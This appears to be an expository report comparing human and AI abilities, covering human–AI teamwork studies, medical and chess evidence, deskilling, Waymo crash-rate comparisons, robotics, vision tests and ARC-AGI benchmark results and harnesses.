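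In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark treats generative AI as the latest of many tools people have built into their thinking, and argues that people will have to become better at judging when to trust it. This relationship differs from Otto's with his notebook and is probably more demanding.

### Three claims about tools

The claim that tools help people think is factual, and researchers can test it one tool and one task at a time. It is enough to require every report of a human baseline to state which tools people had.

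In examining the argument that some tools are part of the mind, the philosopher Brie Gertler gives the example of someone who keeps a calculator clipped to her at all times and consistently uses it. If the calculator is part of her mind, a test that takes it away measures a reduced version of her. Clark and Chalmers still think the abilities people carry everywhere in their brains and bodies are worth studying in their own right.

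Another view is that the intelligent unit is a society together with its tools. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts the extended mind, which starts from one person, with distributed cognition, the study of how people, objects and established practices share mental work. Edwin Hutchins gave the standard example in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). When a US Navy ship was near land, some of its crew measured the directions of landmarks, another sailor recorded the readings, and another drew lines on a chart to find where they crossed. The ship's position came from the whole team's procedure. If intelligence belongs to such groups, an AI system should be compared with a laboratory or a hospital rather than an individual.

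### What changes if tools count

Almost anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers correctly with a calculator, or a million pairs with a spreadsheet. If tools count as part of human ability, people already calculate as well as machines. They can also look up most well-documented facts within a minute or so, which weakens the claim that AI has surpassed them at recall, but not the claim that it is faster.

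Having access to information still falls far short of having expertise. On the science test GPQA, skilled non-experts did far worse than experts even though they could search the web.

If we count people's tools as part of their intelligence, we have to do the same for a machine, whose harness may include a calculator, a search engine, a file of notes and even people. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges Clark's view that a biological organism is always at the centre of an extended mind, and suggests that a machine's thinking could extend to the people it connects with. OpenAI staff passed findings between groups of agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, and one could describe the staff as people using a tool or as parts of a machine.

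When people may use AI too, the comparison is between AI alone and a person with AI. A person who sees the AI's answer can always submit it unchanged, so in principle she cannot do worse than the AI on quality. If she does worse, her changes did more harm than good. The comparison therefore tests whether she can tell when the AI is wrong.

Which comparison is right depends on the decision or claim at stake.

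| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| What can people do when their tools fail? | People with and without their tools |
| Could AI take over a task from the people who do it now? | AI alone against people with their usual tools and colleagues |
| Should professionals use AI? | People with AI against people with their usual tools |
| Should a person check or change the AI's answers? | People with AI against AI alone |
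| Can AI do what no human group can? | AI alone against the best organised group, with enough time |

For medicine, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recommends measuring how well AI performs alone, how well people perform alone and how well people perform with AI. Where it matters, it also recommends measuring the effect on patients. Few studies measure all of these.

### Do people and AI do better together?

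Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. If H, A and C are the three scores, then

augmentation = C − H,
synergy = C − max(H, A).

Augmentation means that people did better with AI than without it. Synergy means that people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference in standard deviations because the experiments used different scales. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of people or AI alone.

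Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues show how this can happen. Both had the same design and the same AI accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel task, people scored 14 points higher with the AI's help, but the combination scored four points lower than the AI alone. In the bird task, the combination did better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to overrule the AI only if they are good at the task themselves. The wider results fit this explanation. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. As AI overtakes people at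 more tasks, more partnerships may therefore do worse than the AI alone.

The type of work also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks that required choosing between fixed options. They gained 0.19 on tasks that required making something, such as a text or an image, but this estimate comes from only 34 of the 370 results and is compatible with no gain. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

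All the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most tested systems far weaker than today's. Results varied widely between experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better. The analysis also leaves out anything that neither people nor AI can do alone, where a partnership would matter most.

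People in these experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that the typical study had 30 trials in a single session, with no practice. Participants were told whether their answers were correct in only 10 of the 74. Synergy was 0.12 standard deviations with this feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure clearly differed from zero. When people also saw explanations of the AI's answers, synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help people only if they can learn which kinds tend to accompany correct answers. But no study had varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

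### Different mistakes

Newer models have not made it easy to combine human and AI judgements. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 paid online raters to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model's statement was a lie. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The raters' answer was right and Sonnet's wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which answer to believe would have scored 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

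Nobody knows that in advance. Suppose a rule picks the human answer in a share a of the cases where only the people are right, and in a share b of those where only the model is right. Its accuracy is

65.3 + 12.7a − 15.5b.

Tossing a coin makes both shares 0.5 and gives 63.9%, which is worse than using the model alone. Beating the model requires a to be at least 1.22 times b, so the rule has to be somewhat better than chance at picking out the right answer. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, people, models and measures of confidence. Even when they used the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better partner.

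Showing people AI suggestions before they answered removed some of the benefit of asking them. In one version, raters saw up to three answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet alone got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on questions it got right. Their overall score hardly changed, so it did not show that they had become much worse at catching the model's errors. The researchers had not designed this as a randomised comparison, and the raters were not specialists. The researchers had also chosen tasks that were hard for models, so the results are little evidence of how often people or models fail at ordinary work.

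People's mistakes overlapped less with either model's than Sonnet's and Google's Gemini's mistakes overlapped with each other, so people still added something that a second model did not. An independent human opinion may therefore be more useful for checking an AI system's work than one formed after reading the AI's answer.

### Doctors and patients with chatbots

Access to GPT-4 did not make physicians much better at diagnosis in a 2024 trial. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work on up to six written cases, and half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

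Other trials have found benefits. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, versus 32.4% for 34 students without one. On one case, no student without the model got it right. Large gains are easier to achieve when the user starts far below the model, and they show augmentation rather than synergy. A study of physicians by McDuff and colleagues, cited in *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, also found that help from a model improved diagnosis.

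Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that writing may suit partnerships between people and AI better. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared texts about end-of-life care in simulated intensive-care cases. Readers rated AI drafts revised by physicians above texts written by physicians or AI alone. On five-point scales, the revised drafts scored 1.1 points higher than the physicians' own texts for empathy but only 0.3 points higher for medical validity. The revised texts had also been through a second draft, which might explain part of the difference.

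Wrong AI suggestions can make clinicians much less accurate. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another study, by contrast, radiologists gave good AI predictions too little weight. *From model failure to system harm* cites an experiment with 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and pictures explaining the advice did not significantly reduce the harm.

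Members of the public had even more trouble using a model's knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. They did worse on this than people without the models, and were no better at choosing what to do.

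Information was lost at several points in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but they also mentioned wrong ones, and people often chose badly among the suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of a dangerous brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

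These models are now old, and the participants were not ill, so they may have tried less hard than real patients. A system that asks good questions could also prevent some of these failures, as AMIE's consultations suggest. But the experiment shows that a model's score on a complete written case can greatly overstate how much the model will help an ordinary person. Tests with simulated participants, played by another model, did not reveal the problem either.

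People can also misjudge whether AI has helped them. In a 2025 trial, which Margondai and colleagues review, being allowed to use AI made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower on projects they knew well, but they believed it had made them 20% faster. Tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may have disappeared, but users' impressions remain weak evidence of a benefit.

### Chess players with engines

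Chess players have used computers to supplement their own judgement for longer than most people have. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. When both players had a computer to catch tactical mistakes, Kasparov's advantage in tactics mattered less.

In 2005, an online chess tournament allowed teams with any combination of people and engines. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran several engines and knew how to use them to analyze positions. They beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers could outweigh greater skill at chess.

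Engines have since become far stronger. Players in top-level correspondence chess are still allowed to use them, and nearly all their games now end in draws. That makes it hard to tell whether the people contribute anything. A person can improve on an engine only by correcting its mistakes, and the best engines make very few. The 2005 result is therefore poor evidence that people with AI will always beat AI alone, though it may still apply in fields where machines make mistakes that people can recognise.

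### What happens to unaided skill

Handing mental work to a tool, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, usually improves performance while the tool is available, but it may leave people less able to do the work without it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. If lost skill caused the whole drop, doctors were finding no adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

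Margondai and colleagues give reasons for doubt. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one would expect both to fall if skill had declined. Only 19 doctors took part. The result is a good reason to run a controlled study, but it does not establish that AI made these doctors worse.

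Evidence on how chatbots affect thinking is weaker still. In one experiment, 54 people wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with neither. In the first session, 83% of the chatbot users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just produced. The study has not gone through peer review, and critics have published problems with its analysis. It also shows little about lasting skill, since people remember less of a text they did not compose. In a survey of 319 office workers, those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, but people may reasonably check less when a task is easy for the AI.

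The evidence that earlier tools weakened people's own abilities is mixed. People who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years. But two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. A review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults found less cognitive impairment among those who used more technology, though this may be partly because people with failing memories stop using computers.

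Chatbots could differ from calculators because they can compose and reason as well as do arithmetic. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) argue that this could make students passive by replacing some of their mental activity. The evidence from Go is more encouraging. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021 and found that the players made better decisions and more novel moves after programs surpassed them. The professionals studied with the programs but had to play their games without them, so they had good reason to learn from the programs.

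Aviation research cited by Margondai and colleagues suggests which skills are most at risk. Pilots who rely on automation can largely still handle the controls, but they get worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. A person supervising an AI system needs those last three skills. If they fade, the person can no longer provide the independent judgement that made a human check useful. Margondai and colleagues recommend practising regularly without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand, and planting known errors in AI output to measure how many human reviewers catch.

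## Seeing, driving and handling objects

In the physical world, how hard people find a task is an especially poor guide to how well a machine will do it. Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they operate, and autonomous racing drones have beaten champion pilots. But robots still fail at most household chores, and models that solve hard mathematics problems misread clocks.

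### How to compare crash rates

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. The rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare fairly because companies and ordinary drivers report different incidents. Until June 2025, US rules required operators of driverless cars to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Ordinary drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report those. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, estimates in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

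Raw collision counts are therefore nearly useless. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) mentions 797 Waymo collisions in six months of federal records. But about 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by counting only crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

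A fair comparison also has to use the same mix of roads for human drivers and the AI. Suppose people have two crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and six in its centre, and a driverless taxi fleet drives three quarters of its miles in the centre. The human rate to compare the fleet with is then 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5 crashes per million miles, whatever the citywide average is.

A third mistake is to compare rates that count different things. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi company counts only its own cars and their miles, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles involved in crashes per million miles. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than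 human drivers* found this mistake in a Bloomberg article, which made Waymo look worse by comparing its rate of involvement in fatal crashes with the number of deaths per mile driven by humans.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company publishes crash rates for surface streets, which exclude motorways.

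| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | People | Reduction | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The ranges are based on Waymo's crash counts, about 3, 180 and 80. They reflect chance variation in those counts but not uncertainty in the human rates, so the real uncertainty is larger.

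Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than for human drivers (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than for human drivers.

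Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 977 incidents involving driverless or supervised cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 genuine crashes met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of nonfatal injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). In Austin, its overall rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on only two crashes.

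The human rate is the weakest part of both comparisons. Waymo estimates that people in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS estimate 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes that the police recorded, across the whole urban area. A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's own injury rate for all its cities, 0.67, with the IIHS figure for people, 1.49. Waymo would still have 55% fewer injury crashes, though the cities and years do not quite match.

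### Objections to the driving figures

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. A driverless taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort crash reports from all US operators by type. Among the more severe crashes, 66% of those with human drivers injured somebody, compared with 28% of those involving driverless cars. When the driverless car had someone in it, 44% of crashes caused an injury, so empty cars explain about 42% of the 38-point difference. They can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

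Another objection is that the human figures include old cars and drunk or distracted drivers. Infobae reports that critics say the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data weaken the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in a study of 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models. But the data cannot show whether Waymo is safer than a careful driver, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

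Professional drivers would be another demanding baseline. According to a New York report quoted by Miller (2026), Waymo has more crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the city's for-hire cars, but Miller rejects this claim. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that one or two more would change the rate substantially.

The comparisons also cover a limited range of driving conditions. Gizmodo points out that they leave out motorways, where about a quarter of human driving takes place, and that none of Waymo's five areas gets much snow. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Their results cover only Waymo. Other US operators publish little or no mileage data. One of them, Cruise, stopped its driverless service in October 2023, the same month that one of its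 cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

Waymo's cars can still request information from a remote worker when they encounter something confusing. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company told Congress that these workers have never driven its cars remotely on US roads. Waymo (2026) says about 70 of them are on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles, so they could not be steering most of the fleet. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) complains that the industry discloses very little about this work. Because remote workers help the cars, the safety record measures the whole service, including its staff, just as a model's test score measures the model together with its harness.

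Much of the evidence also depends on Waymo's honesty. The law requires the company to report crashes, but Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and the IIHS researchers had to use that mileage too. For false mileage to explain the whole 68% difference they found, Waymo would have had to claim about three times as many miles as it drove.

There is strong evidence that Waymo prevents injuries on the surface streets it serves, but still little evidence on whether it prevents deaths. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or 1.1 per 50 million miles, the distance Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as those drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

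### Robots in sport

In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that their drone, Swift, had beaten champion pilots in races through a course of seven gates. Its three opponents, two of them former international league champions, had a week to practise on the course. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. Equal opponents could split 25 races 15 to 10 by chance, so the result is stronger evidence that Swift matched the champions than that it surpassed them.

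Swift trained by trial and error in a simulator, which took less than an hour on a desktop computer. Simulators never match reality exactly, so the researchers recorded real flights, measured how the drone's movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, and added those differences to the simulation. Fast reactions also helped. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to respond to what it sensed, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot. At 80 kilometres an hour, a drone travels 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.9 metres in 220. Swift also had motion sensors, while the pilots had only the picture from the drone's camera.

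Swift's skill was narrow. It had the positions of the gates in advance, and a change in the lighting could disrupt it. The human pilots could often keep flying after a collision, which Swift had not learned to do. In April 2025, a drone with a single camera from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. At the next edition, in January 2026, the human champion MinChan Kim narrowly beat the best autonomous drone.

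Table tennis is harder to simulate, because a small difference in spin changes where the ball goes and the opponent keeps changing tactics. A Google DeepMind robot played 29 people in 2024 and won 13 matches. It beat all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players, but it lost to every advanced player and could not serve. In 2026 Sony AI described a stronger robot, Ace, which won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals. Ace followed the ball with cameras placed around the court, some of which register changes in brightness as they happen instead of taking whole pictures at intervals. A human player has one viewpoint and much slower reactions, so part of the robot's ability comes from better equipment.

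### Household work

Stanford HAI reports a 12% success rate for household tasks, compared with 89.4% for the best system on RLBench, a set of simulated exercises for robot arms, such as opening a drawer. The 12% closely matches the winning result in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which programs controlled a two-armed robot through 50 household chores. If that contest is the source, the houses were simulated too, and "real" describes only the chores. The contest's winner scored about 26% with credit for partly finished work.

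The length of the chores could explain much of the gap between the two figures. A robot that completed each step of a chore 89.4% of the time would finish a 19-step chore only about 12% of the time (0.894^19 ≈ 0.12), if its failures were independent and it never corrected one. A person who drops a sock picks it up again, so people's small mistakes don't add up in this way.

Robots do much better at chores they have practised. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The robot had learned from its own attempts and from people who corrected it as it worked. The following month, the company gave its robots extra training on chores such as washing a greasy pan and unlocking a door with a key, and they succeeded in about half of their attempts. The company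 chose and ran these tests itself, and the results are not comparable with the 12%. They suggest that a robot can now become reliable at a few chores, but not that it could do any chore in an unfamiliar house. Newer robots may do better.

### Seeing

Many visual tests that are easy for people are hard for general models. Bengio and colleagues write that the weaknesses of leading systems include counting the objects in a picture and reasoning about physical space. On ClockBench, the test of reading analog clocks, the best score rose from about 13% in September 2025 to 50.6% (GPT-5.4) by spring 2026, still far below the human score. Models released since then may have narrowed the gap further. The human baseline comes from only five people, but most adults can read a clock, so a larger sample probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

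Such errors evidently arise in part because models rely on what they have learned about familiar things instead of on the details in the picture. An Vo and colleagues found this in 2025 when they edited pictures, for example by giving an animal an extra leg or adding a stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. The models counted correctly in the original pictures but only about 17% of the time in the edited ones, where they usually gave the normal number.

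Machines do better than people on other image tasks. In 2014 Andrej Karpathy tested himself on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, including more than 100 dog breeds. He made five guesses per picture, and all five were wrong for 5.1% of the pictures. The following year, a Microsoft network reduced this error rate to 3.57%. The human figure comes from only one person, and the network did better partly because it could recognise obscure breeds.

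In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, it would tell which was which 97% of the time. Eye doctors did not know that the photographs contained this information. With enough correctly labelled examples, which in this case came from medical records, a network can learn a pattern that no person has noticed.

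### Moravec's observation

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests as well as adults, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so human brains do both well and without conscious effort. People find abstract reasoning hard because it is recent and their brains have had little time to adapt to it.

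This explains why people find seeing and grasping easy, but it is a poor guide to what is hard for machines. Walking over rough ground is an ancient skill, yet in 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich reported that a four-legged robot trained in simulation had hiked up a Swiss mountain in about the time recommended for people. Evolution cannot have prepared anyone to read clock dials, which are much more recent than chess, although people use an ancient visual system to read them.

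A shortage of data explains more of the cases. Language models learn from trillions of words people had already written, but nobody had stored a comparable record of how hands move and what they feel when folding a shirt. Pictures of clocks are common, but advertisers usually set the clocks to about ten past ten, and few captions give the time. Machines do very well when they have many reliably labelled examples, as with the eye photographs.

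The third common explanation is that practice in the physical world is slow and expensive. A robot that drops a glass has to wait for someone to sweep up, whereas a simulated drone can crash thousands of times in an hour at almost no cost. This fits the success of drones and walking robots, whose physics is fairly easy to simulate, and the difficulty of handling cloth and food, which are harder to simulate. It doesn't explain the difficulty of reading clocks, since a program could draw millions of clock faces and check the answers at little cost. Inexpensive practice wasn't enough in the BEHAVIOR contest either, where simulated robots still failed at most chores. Long tasks and unfamiliar rooms are difficult even in simulation.

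Moravec's observation is also a poor basis for predicting what machines will never do. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something too complicated for a computer to learn from rules. Waymo's cars now make that turn routinely. The company reports that its cars have had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and estimates that human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance.

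## Unfamiliar problems and learning from experience

AlphaZero played 44 million practice games of chess, while a grandmaster may have played a few tens of thousands. AlphaZero plays better, but the grandmaster learned far more from each game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had.

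A test score measures only skill, and developers can raise a system's skill at almost any known task by giving it more practice or building in more knowledge. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the system learns efficiently. Chollet wanted tasks that nobody could have practised and that require almost no prior knowledge.

### Coloured grids

Each puzzle in his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows several pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts and no credit for a nearly correct answer. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle in which red lines act as mirrors and the solver must draw light-blue diamonds symmetrically around them. The puzzles assume only ideas that people acquire very early,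 such as that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, often with several steps that build on one another. People take about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the originals.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, says that humans can solve 100% of the tasks, meaning that each task was solved by at least some of the people tested. The average person scores much lower. Vahdati and colleagues cite a study in which the average online worker solved 77% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and another in which the average person scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

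| Test | Average person | Early machine score | Later machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77% | about 20% (2020) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% | 3% (May 2025) | 95% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, according to OpenAI) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 48% (OpenAI's estimate) | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The people and the machines did not always attempt the same set of puzzles, so small differences in score mean little. But the best systems score well above the average person on both grid tests.

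### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with 135 simple computer games. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game uses a board of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player learns how the guards behave only by meeting them.

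The first level is easy and introduces the basic idea, while later levels combine what the player has learned. To prevent success by luck, the designers rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, the level score is

(h / a)²,

with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. At release, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% on a set of 55 games that the foundation keeps private. A system could get that score by completing the first level of four games as efficiently as people and failing everything else.

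The human baseline has also changed. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten players and that Opus 4.6 had scored 0.25%. The April version of the technical report uses a player near the middle of those who completed the level, which is easier to match.

OpenAI estimates from the published game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so here, as with the grids, "humans can solve 100%" does not mean that a typical person scores 100%. Testers who got stuck received nothing for the later levels, and many who finished used more actions than the baseline. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but anyone can check its estimate against the records.

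Scores in the standard harness rose slowly and then very fast. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

### What the two harnesses measure

Astra's 99.9% came from a harness that uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's reasoning and condense long histories. In the standard harness, as OpenAI described it in July, the model saw a record of its moves and its short notes, but the harness discarded its reasoning after every action. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too, so the model had to work out the game repeatedly. On the public games, OpenAI's features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

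Keeping this material helped Astra more than thinking longer about each move. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness with reasoning set to maximum.

The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because all of them work under the same conditions. The provider's harness gives a better idea of what customers can get from a model. It is also closer to the conditions of the human testers, who could remember their reasoning from earlier in the game. But the testers did not have an exact record of every board or anything to write on.

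A harness can also contain a solution to the test. The technical report describes a harness, built by researchers who had seen a few of the games, that raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without the harness. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. By that rule, Astra's 99.9% is a fair result.

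In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. This result is best treated as unconfirmed. It would be a gain of 0.1 points if it came from the provider's harness, but 37 points if it came from the standard one.

### Better reasoning or more practice

Astra's results are good evidence that models have improved at unfamiliar problems. The games in the main test are private, and the designers made them different from the public ones. In the provider's harness, Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline, so it was not simply trying everything. Once a leading model had understood the rules of a game, it generally played about as efficiently as people did. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games they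 solved.

In a separate test where Astra could also run code, it wrote a program to find paths through the guarded maze. It then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the board. The human testers had no such tools, so comparing Astra with them here wouldn't be fair, but the test shows a model building and correcting an account of an unfamiliar problem.

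The other explanation is that developers gave their models a lot of practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles and train on them, since a program can check the answers. With millions of such puzzles in training, a private test question may be new but still similar to some of them. The technical report argues that something like this happened with both grid tests, intentionally or not. During one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the numbers that ARC files assign to colours, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

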